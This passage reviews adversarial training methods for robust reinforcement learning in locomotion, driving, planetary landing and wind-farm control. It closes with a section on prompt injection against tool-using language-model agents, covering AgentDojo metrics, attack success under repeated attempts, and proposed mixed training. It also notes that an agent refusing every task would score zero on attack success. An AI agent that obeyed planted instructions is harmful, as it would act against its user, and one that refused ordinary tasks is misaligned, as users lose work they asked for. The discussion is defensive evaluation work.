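Foffano and colleagues named their diffusion method AD-RRL, for adversarial diffusion for robust reinforcement learning. The diffusion model learns from nominal episodes, and the policy trains on low-reward trajectories that the model generates from real starting states. A second network predicts a trajectory's total reward, and each denoising step uses its gradient to nudge the states, but not the actions, toward lower reward. A separate guidance step keeps the actions consistent with what the policy would do.

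With $N$ denoising steps, each nudge moves the sample by $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)/N}$ standard deviations, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of worst trajectories that training should concentrate on. With 100 steps, that is about 0.21 for the worst 10% of trajectories and 0.30 for the worst 1%. Foffano and colleagues intend this to ensure that no trajectory becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. But their proof checks the ratio only at the centre of each shifted distribution, and samples further out can exceed the limit, so the formula is a reasonable guide to the adversary's strength but not a strict cap.

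Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps under standard physics. The tests then changed mass, friction and gravity on the hopper and half-cheetah, mass and friction on the walker, motor strength on a reaching arm, and masses and gravity on the pendulum. In the published curves, AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods, including domain randomisation and M2TD3, in most tests. PPO and TRPO were surprisingly robust. Model-free methods with twice as many training steps still did no better than AD-RRL on average.

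The returns at standard physics, with their standard errors, help in judging those baselines:

| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 ± 14 | 4,126 ± 247 | 4,358 ± 187 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,489 ± 457 |
| PPO | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,408 ± 546 | 1,894 ± 349 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,429 ± 559 | 2,385 ± 589 |
| M2TD3 | 362 ± 14 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,948 ± 599 |

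AD-RRL's win over M2TD3 on the hopper is weak evidence, because M2TD3 had barely learned to hop in this comparison. In Tanabe and colleagues' own experiments, M2TD3's return on a hopper was 2,880 even at the worst parameters. PolyGRAD is a much better comparison, because AD-RRL is PolyGRAD plus adversarial guidance. At standard physics, the difference between the two is within the noise on the half-cheetah and nearly so on the walker, but AD-RRL was more robust to large changes in the physics. The adversarial guidance therefore seems to help.

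AD-RRL's performance still dropped under extreme changes to the physics in some tests. Foffano and colleagues suggest that the generator produces trajectories that are difficult but plausible under the training physics, and extreme physics may produce movements that would be implausible under it. This is consistent with the limits of clean data, since a generator trained only on data from walking on carpet has no examples of how a foot slides on ice.

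### RACER: an adversary that backs off

RACER, whose adversary backs off when the robot is near a fall, stays closer to RARL. Its mass and friction sweeps run with the adversary switched off, so they measure performance under changed physics throughout training. The most informative comparison is on the walker, where backing off did better than ignoring the risk of a fall. But backing off also weakens the adversary in some states, so it changes both the amount and the timing of adversarial experience. Separating these effects would require a control with a uniformly weaker adversary.

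### Adversaries against domain randomisation

Whether training against an adversary works better than domain randomisation depends mostly on which physical properties the trainer randomises and how widely. In Vinitsky and colleagues' tests, a poorly chosen friction range made domain randomisation perform worse than a single adversary on the half-cheetah, although domain randomisation did better on the hopper and ant.

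RobustRLlib's locomotion tests go well beyond the training range, and SAC with domain randomisation still performed best when the dynamics changed. Chen and colleagues trained PPO to open a drawer with a robot arm under randomised friction, mass, damping, motor response and delay, then tested it in 14 conditions that each moved one property outside its training range. Across three seeds, it opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but none of those episodes stayed within the limit on strain at the arm's joints, compared with 84% for SPiDR, a method that also penalises uncertain safety outcomes. A policy can therefore succeed under new dynamics while causing damage that the main reward doesn't measure.

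On Kim and Sreenath's quadrotor, domain randomisation had a slightly lower tracking error than RARL and about half the crash rate, though with so few flights the crash rates may not really differ. RAPO beat both by randomising the physics and then concentrating on the worst results. M2TD3 and MRPO similarly combine randomisation with a focus on the worst results. Both improved worst-case returns over plain randomisation on most tasks, though their average returns were often lower.

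An adversary that applies forces has the clearest advantage when nobody knows which properties to randomise, but its coverage is hard to predict. In Zouitine and colleagues' benchmark, training the half-cheetah with RARL improved its worst result somewhat but reduced its average return over the grid by more than 90%. If the designer can list the likely errors, randomising them is the simpler method to try first, and using an adversary is justified only if it performs better with the same amount of simulation.

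### Which studies vary the mix

Comparing RARL with PPO shows the effect of having an adversary in every episode rather than none, but it can't show whether alternating between nominal and adversarial environments would be better than either. Testing that requires varying the share of adversarial episodes while keeping the algorithm, adversary and training budget fixed.

| Study | What differs between the agents | Changed physics in the tests |
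|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Share of steps with a replaced action, 1 to 20% | Mass |
| *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* | Share of data collected under attack: none, half or all | None (false observations) |
| Ayabe and colleagues | Share of attacked experience and its schedule | None (torque errors) |
| Pinto and colleagues | Whole algorithm | Mass, friction |
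| Chen and colleagues | Whole algorithm | Gravity, build, motor strength, friction, wind |
| Kim and Sreenath | Whole algorithm, or parts of RAPO | Mass, inertia, friction, motor torque, payload |
| Foffano and colleagues | Whole algorithm, with or without adversarial guidance | Mass, friction, gravity, motor strength |
| RACER | Whole algorithm, or the adversary's response to a likely fall | Mass, friction |

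Of these studies, only the one by Tessler and colleagues varies how much of the training is adversarial and also tests unfamiliar physics. Their hopper robot coped best with new masses when the adversary replaced 10 to 15% of its actions. This result gives some support for mixing normal and adversarial training, but it comes from one robot with five seeds per setting. The attacks also switched on and off within episodes, so the study didn't directly test alternating whole episodes.

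RAPO and AD-RRL show that the adversarial share of training depends on what is counted. Both collect all their simulator episodes in the nominal environment, so their adversarial share of episodes is zero. Yet RAPO makes every critic target pessimistic, and AD-RRL trains its policy entirely on trajectories generated to go badly. Neither study tests an even mix of normal and adversarial training. This would be simple with AD-RRL, because the adversarial nudges could be switched off for half the generated trajectories without changing anything else.

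RobustRLlib already has a setting for the missing experiment with RARL, the "zero-force probability", which determines how often the adversary applies no force. Chen and colleagues set it to 0 on the hopper, half-cheetah and walker, so those robots had no planned nominal experience. They set it to 0.25 in the maze and, in the car race, to 0.25 for the PPO version and 0.5 for the TRPO version. They kept it fixed for each task, and the settings tables don't show whether it applies per step or per episode.

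An experimenter could choose between the nominal and adversarial environments once per episode, testing probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the three walking and running robots. Training every protagonist for the same number of steps, with ten seeds per setting, would take 150 runs. Chen and colleagues report that a PPO run of 2 million steps on the walker took about 0.8 hours on one H100 processor, so the protagonists would need roughly 120 processor-hours, and training the adversaries might double that. Testing the frozen policies with the dynamics changed by 10 to 40% would show whether nominal episodes improve performance under unseen dynamics or only preserve the return in the nominal environment.

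## Uses in driving, landing, wind farms and language-model agents

A self-driving car spends nearly all its time in ordinary traffic, so a policy that copes only with emergencies is of little use. Two recent driving methods therefore train on ordinary episodes as well as adversarial ones. Studies of planetary landing and wind farms show what can happen when training omits ordinary episodes. None of these studies varies only the share of ordinary episodes, so they can show that a scheme works but not which share is best.

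In both driving methods, the adversary is another car. The researchers replay nine-second scenes of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths in normal episodes, but in attacked episodes one of them follows a generated path. The same steering command may then lead to a crash, so the attack changes the transition dynamics even though the physics of the agent's car stay the same.

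### SAGE: attacks built from recent driving

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, a generator whose aggressiveness the trainer can set with a single number. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model that predicts how traffic will move, one with 90% of the weight on danger and 10% on realism, and the other with the reverse.

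A path that hits the car gets a danger score of $10(1 - t/T)$, where $t$ is the time of the collision and $T$ the length of the scene. A crash a quarter of the way through scores 7.5. A path that misses the car gets a score of $e^{-0.2d}$, where $d$ is the smallest distance in metres between the two cars' centres, so passing at 5 metres scores 0.37. Fine-tuning compares paths in pairs, and any path that stays on the road and avoids the other traffic ranks above any path that doesn't, whatever their danger scores.

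To set the aggressiveness, SAGE averages the parameters of the two copies:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the generated traffic is close to normal, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is as aggressive as the dangerous copy. The training loop then works like this:

1. After each episode, store the path the car took.
2. With probability $p$, attack the next episode. The generator takes the car's most recent paths as a guide to where it will drive and produces a threatening path for another vehicle.
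3. Otherwise, replay the recorded traffic unchanged.
4. Update the driving policy with TD3 throughout.

The schedule makes attacks more frequent by raising the probability $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, and stronger by raising the weight on danger from 0.5 to 1. According to the paper's text, $p$ reaches 0.9 halfway through training, but in its formula $p$ reaches that value only at the end. If all episodes are equally long, the average adversarial share is 70% by the text and 50% by the formula. In both versions, about one episode in ten is still normal at the end.

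Attacks aimed at the car's recent paths cause fewer collisions when the car can react. At its most aggressive setting, SAGE caused a collision in 76% of scenes when the car replayed its recorded path, but in 28% when a trained policy drove it. Many attacked episodes are therefore close calls that the policy can get through without crashing and learn from.

Nie and colleagues trained on 300 scenes and tested on 70 others. They compared SAGE with CAT, an earlier generator that picks the path most likely to hit the car, and with a hand-written rule for cutting the car off. The table shows average reward and the share of episodes with a collision.

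| Policy trained on | Normal traffic | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks (collisions) | Rule-based attacks (collisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 52.0 / 16% | 45.1 / 31% | 31% | 33% |
| CAT | 46.8 / 18% | 37.7 / 37% | 30% | 39% |
| Rule-based attacks | 44.6 / 13% | 33.0 / 33% | 35% | 29% |
| Recorded traffic only | 50.2 / 23% | 41.3 / 44% | 45% | 46% |

Training with SAGE reduced collisions under every attack without lowering reward in normal traffic. The small rise in that reward could be noise, because it is well below the standard deviation of 5.3 for the policy trained on recorded traffic. The policy trained on rule-based attacks had the fewest collisions in normal traffic, but it drove about a third slower than the SAGE policy and completed less of its route.

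The CAT and rule-based columns show how the SAGE policy did against unfamiliar attackers. Each attack-trained policy had the fewest collisions against its own generator, which suggests some overfitting, but the SAGE policy was a close second against the other two generators. The tests didn't change the car's mass, tyres or brakes.

The paper credits the rising schedule with preventing the policy from forgetting normal driving. But its ablations change only how the generator learns, and no run keeps $p$ fixed, so the realism of SAGE's attacks could explain the result just as well.

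### ADV-0: attacks that stay close to natural traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which ties the attacks to real traffic more formally. Let $P_{\text{prior}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a traffic model gives to path $y$ in scene $x$, and let $J(y)$ be the driving policy's return when another car follows that path. The ideal attacker draws paths with probability

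$$P_{\text{adv}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-J(y)/\tau}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly damage counts against plausibility. Suppose the other car can keep its lane, which has a probability of 90% and leaves our car a return of 50. It can also cut in sharply, with a probability of just under 10% and a return of 40, or spin across the road, with a probability of 0.01% and a return of 30. At $\tau = 5$, the attacker keeps its lane 55% of the time, cuts in 45% of the time and almost never spins. At $\tau = 1$, it spins 96% of the time. The traffic model therefore keeps attacks natural only if the temperature is high enough.

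ADV-0 approximates this distribution by having the generator propose 32 paths and estimating the return for each. To avoid running the simulator 32 times, it compares each path with the last five paths the car took in the same scene. The estimates rank two candidates correctly 80% of the time. After every five policy updates, ADV-0 also fine-tunes the generator to make the more damaging paths more likely, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the original traffic model.

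In the paper's experiments, $\tau = 0.1$ worked best for choosing among the candidates. Lower values overwhelmed the policy early in training, and $\tau = 5$ made the attacks too close to random. But a crash loses 10 points on the paper's reward scale, and at $\tau = 0.1$ ADV-0 is about 22,000 times as likely to pick one path over another if it lowers the policy's return by just one point more. Unless the code rescales the returns, ADV-0 nearly always chooses the candidate it estimates to be worst for the policy. In that case, the attacks stay natural mainly because the generator proposes natural paths.

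The attacker targets the car's whole reward, not just collisions, so it also learns to make the car stall or leave its lane. In a test of the selected attacks, 21% caused a failure other than a collision, compared with 8% when the attacker targeted only collisions.

The mix of normal and adversarial training is hard to reconstruct. The paper says that all its adversarial methods shared one schedule for the frequency and intensity of attacks, but the only part of the schedule it gives is a minimum probability of 0.1. Its pseudocode includes an attack in every episode.

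The experiments used 400 scenes for training and 100 for testing, with five seeds for each of six learning algorithms. The table gives average reward and crash rate across the algorithms.

| Policy trained on | Normal traffic | ADV-0 attacks | SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 49.6 / 16% | 44.6 / 29% | 45.2 / 26% |
| ADV-0 without generator updates | 46.4 / 17% | 41.0 / 32% | 42.2 / 27% |
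| CAT | 46.5 / 18% | 40.7 / 33% | 41.4 / 31% |
| Rule-based attacks | 42.8 / 20% | 39.1 / 33% | 39.5 / 31% |
| Recorded traffic only | 42.9 / 21% | 36.8 / 37% | 37.7 / 34% |

No policy in this table trained on SAGE attacks, so the last column is a fair test of how each policy handles unfamiliar attackers. ADV-0 did best on this test and also raised normal reward by 15% over training on recorded traffic. The generated paths may have helped by adding variety to only 400 recorded scenes, though the poor results at $\tau = 5$ suggest that variety isn't the whole explanation.

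Regularly updating the adversarial generator reduced crashes. With TD3, the crash rate averaged over all test conditions was 25.5% with regular updates, 34.4% with training on recorded traffic alone, and 37.8% when the generator was fine-tuned once against the untrained policy and then frozen.

The two driving papers report opposite effects of CAT on TD3's normal reward. CAT lowered it from 50.2 to 46.8 in Nie and colleagues' experiments but raised it slightly, from 47.8 to 49.0, in the ADV-0 experiments. The schedule may explain the difference, but so could noise, since the standard deviations in Nie and colleagues' comparison were 4 to 5 points.

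The most demanding test used 500 other recorded scenes, chosen for their near-collisions, hard braking or rare manoeuvres. Human drivers produced these situations, so they don't share the quirks of any generator, although the test still ran in the simulator. When the surrounding traffic could react, the policy trained on recorded traffic spent 70% of the time in situations where only very hard braking would avoid a collision, compared with 45% for CAT and 34% for ADV-0. Near misses fell from 90% of episodes to 63%, but this measure excludes episodes that end in a crash, and the paper gives no crash rate for these scenes.

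The paper also proves a lower bound on return in real traffic. The bound subtracts a penalty that grows with the square root of the KL divergence between the updated generator and the original traffic model. At the reported divergence of 0.27 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is about 73 times the largest possible state value. The bound is therefore too loose to show that ADV-0 helps with real rare events, and the evidence for that comes from the tests.

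### Planetary landing: three stages in sequence

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated lunar lander in separate stages instead of mixing normal and adversarial episodes. The lander is a point mass that chooses the direction and size of its thrust. Both the lander and the adversary learn with PPO.

1. The lander learns in the nominal environment from random starting positions.
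2. It continues under random disturbances of increasing intensity.
3. An adversary takes over the disturbances, and the two players learn in alternation.

The adversary can apply an outside force, tilt the thrust and reduce the engine's fuel efficiency. Its disturbances have the same limits as the random ones, and it can change each only a little per step. It still found sequences that clearly worsened the landings of the policy from the second stage. Independent random draws tend to cancel out, as in Vinitsky and colleagues' wind example, so tests with random disturbances can overstate how robust a policy is.

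Leiva-Vélez and colleagues describe the game as zero-sum, but the two players' rewards don't sum to zero. The lander earns reward for following a reference path with little thrust, while the adversary's reward is the lander's final distance from the landing pad. An attack that makes the lander hit the centre of the pad at high speed earns the adversary nothing. Training may therefore give the lander little practice at avoiding hard landings.

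The tests varied the three disturbances separately and together, with 100 landings per setting, and included disturbances larger than any in training. The policy from the first stage performed worse as soon as any disturbance appeared. Random training helped in most conditions. Adversarial training helped further under strong disturbances but reduced precision under mild ones. The paper shows these results only as plots and doesn't report the number of training seeds, so the size of the gain and the loss is uncertain.

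This is the pattern to expect when training ends with a long block of attacked episodes. The lander's observations include the current disturbances, so a single policy could in principle fly differently in calm and rough conditions. The lost precision therefore probably comes from the order of the training episodes rather than from an unavoidable conflict between the two conditions.

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call for continuously interleaving nominal, random and adversarial episodes, but they haven't yet tested this. A fair test would also extend the second stage by the number of steps in the third, because the adversarially trained lander had more practice than the lander it was compared with.

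### Wind farms: forgetting and recovery

A wind turbine leaves a wake of slower air behind it. Turning the front turbine slightly out of the wind can steer its wake past the turbine behind it and raise their total power. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained a controller to do this for two simulated turbines while an adversary falsified its sensor readings. The controller's reward was the power gained over turbines that face the wind.

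The adversary could shift the readings of wind speed by up to 4 m/s, wind direction by 10°, turbine angle by 20° and power by 0.5 MW. These are large errors, since the true wind speed was only 6 to 7 m/s. Each error started at zero and could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 10 seconds.

Quick and colleagues compared three ways of training the two players with PPO, using 250,000 steps per iteration.

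| Procedure | Opponent during the controller's training | Performance with clean sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Only the latest adversary | Lowest at iteration 4, rising again after iteration 6 |
| Synthetic self-play | A random draw from all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise | Best in nearly all iterations, but fell after iteration 8 |
| Self-play | An adversary that learns at the same time | Dipped after the first iteration, then slowly recovered |

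None of the procedures reserves episodes for clean sensors. Synthetic self-play comes closest because it keeps ordinary noise in its pool of opponents, which may be why it did well with clean sensors for so long. But it draws uniformly from that pool as the pool grows, so the share of episodes with ordinary noise shrinks to about a tenth by the ninth iteration.

The paper's two accounts of the arms race don't fully agree. In one, the controller performed worst with clean sensors at iteration 4. In the other, the controller from iteration 9 had lost its ability to work with clean sensors, and the controller from iteration 6 had lost its ability to work with ordinary noise. Both accounts show that a controller can lose its skill under normal conditions during adversarial training.

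It is less clear how the arms-race controller recovered without any clean episodes. Its later adversaries may have been weaker, which would have made training closer to normal operation. They did less damage than the first adversary to a separate expert controller that chooses turbine angles with a wake model. Each attack also takes at least 100 seconds to reach full strength, so the controller gets a short stretch of nearly clean readings in every episode.

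For the final comparison, Quick and colleagues took the best controller and the strongest adversary from each procedure, along with a controller trained only on random noise. The arms-race controller's worst result was a 7.9% power gain, while the noise-trained controller's worst was a 39% loss, far worse than not steering.

The 7.9% may not be the arms-race controller's worst case. Each new adversary in the arms race trains to defeat the latest controller, and the paper reports that these adversaries consistently dominated the controllers they trained against. The final comparison includes only one arms-race adversary, which may not be the one trained against the chosen controller.

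The test winds also came from the same narrow range as the training winds, so the study covers unfamiliar sensor attacks but not new wind conditions. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary widely between training seeds and would almost certainly differ with other seeds. The ranking of the three procedures is therefore tentative.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent that reads web pages or emails and uses tools can encounter prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. This resembles a false observation more than altered physics, because the planted text changes what the agent reads but not how its tools work. The equivalent of mixed training would be to plant such text in a fixed share of the training tasks and leave the rest clean.

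*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses measures that would suit a test of this training. It runs agents in AgentDojo, a test framework for agents that use tools, and records:

- how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack
- how often it completes the user's task under attack
- how often it carries out the attacker's instruction.

The first two correspond to nominal and attacked return. The attack success rate has to be measured separately, because an agent can complete the user's task and also do what the attacker wants. But the rate is misleading on its own, since an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero.

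The paper also reports how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 40% of the time. An agent that looks safe after a single attempt may therefore be easy for a persistent attacker to exploit.

The study attacks existing agents and doesn't train them, so it provides no evidence about what share of training tasks should be attacked. It tests whether attacks optimised on a few tasks also work on unfamiliar tasks and domains, but that measures how well the attacks generalise. An experiment equivalent to testing on unseen dynamics would train an agent on some types of injection and test it on others, while checking that it still completes ordinary tasks.
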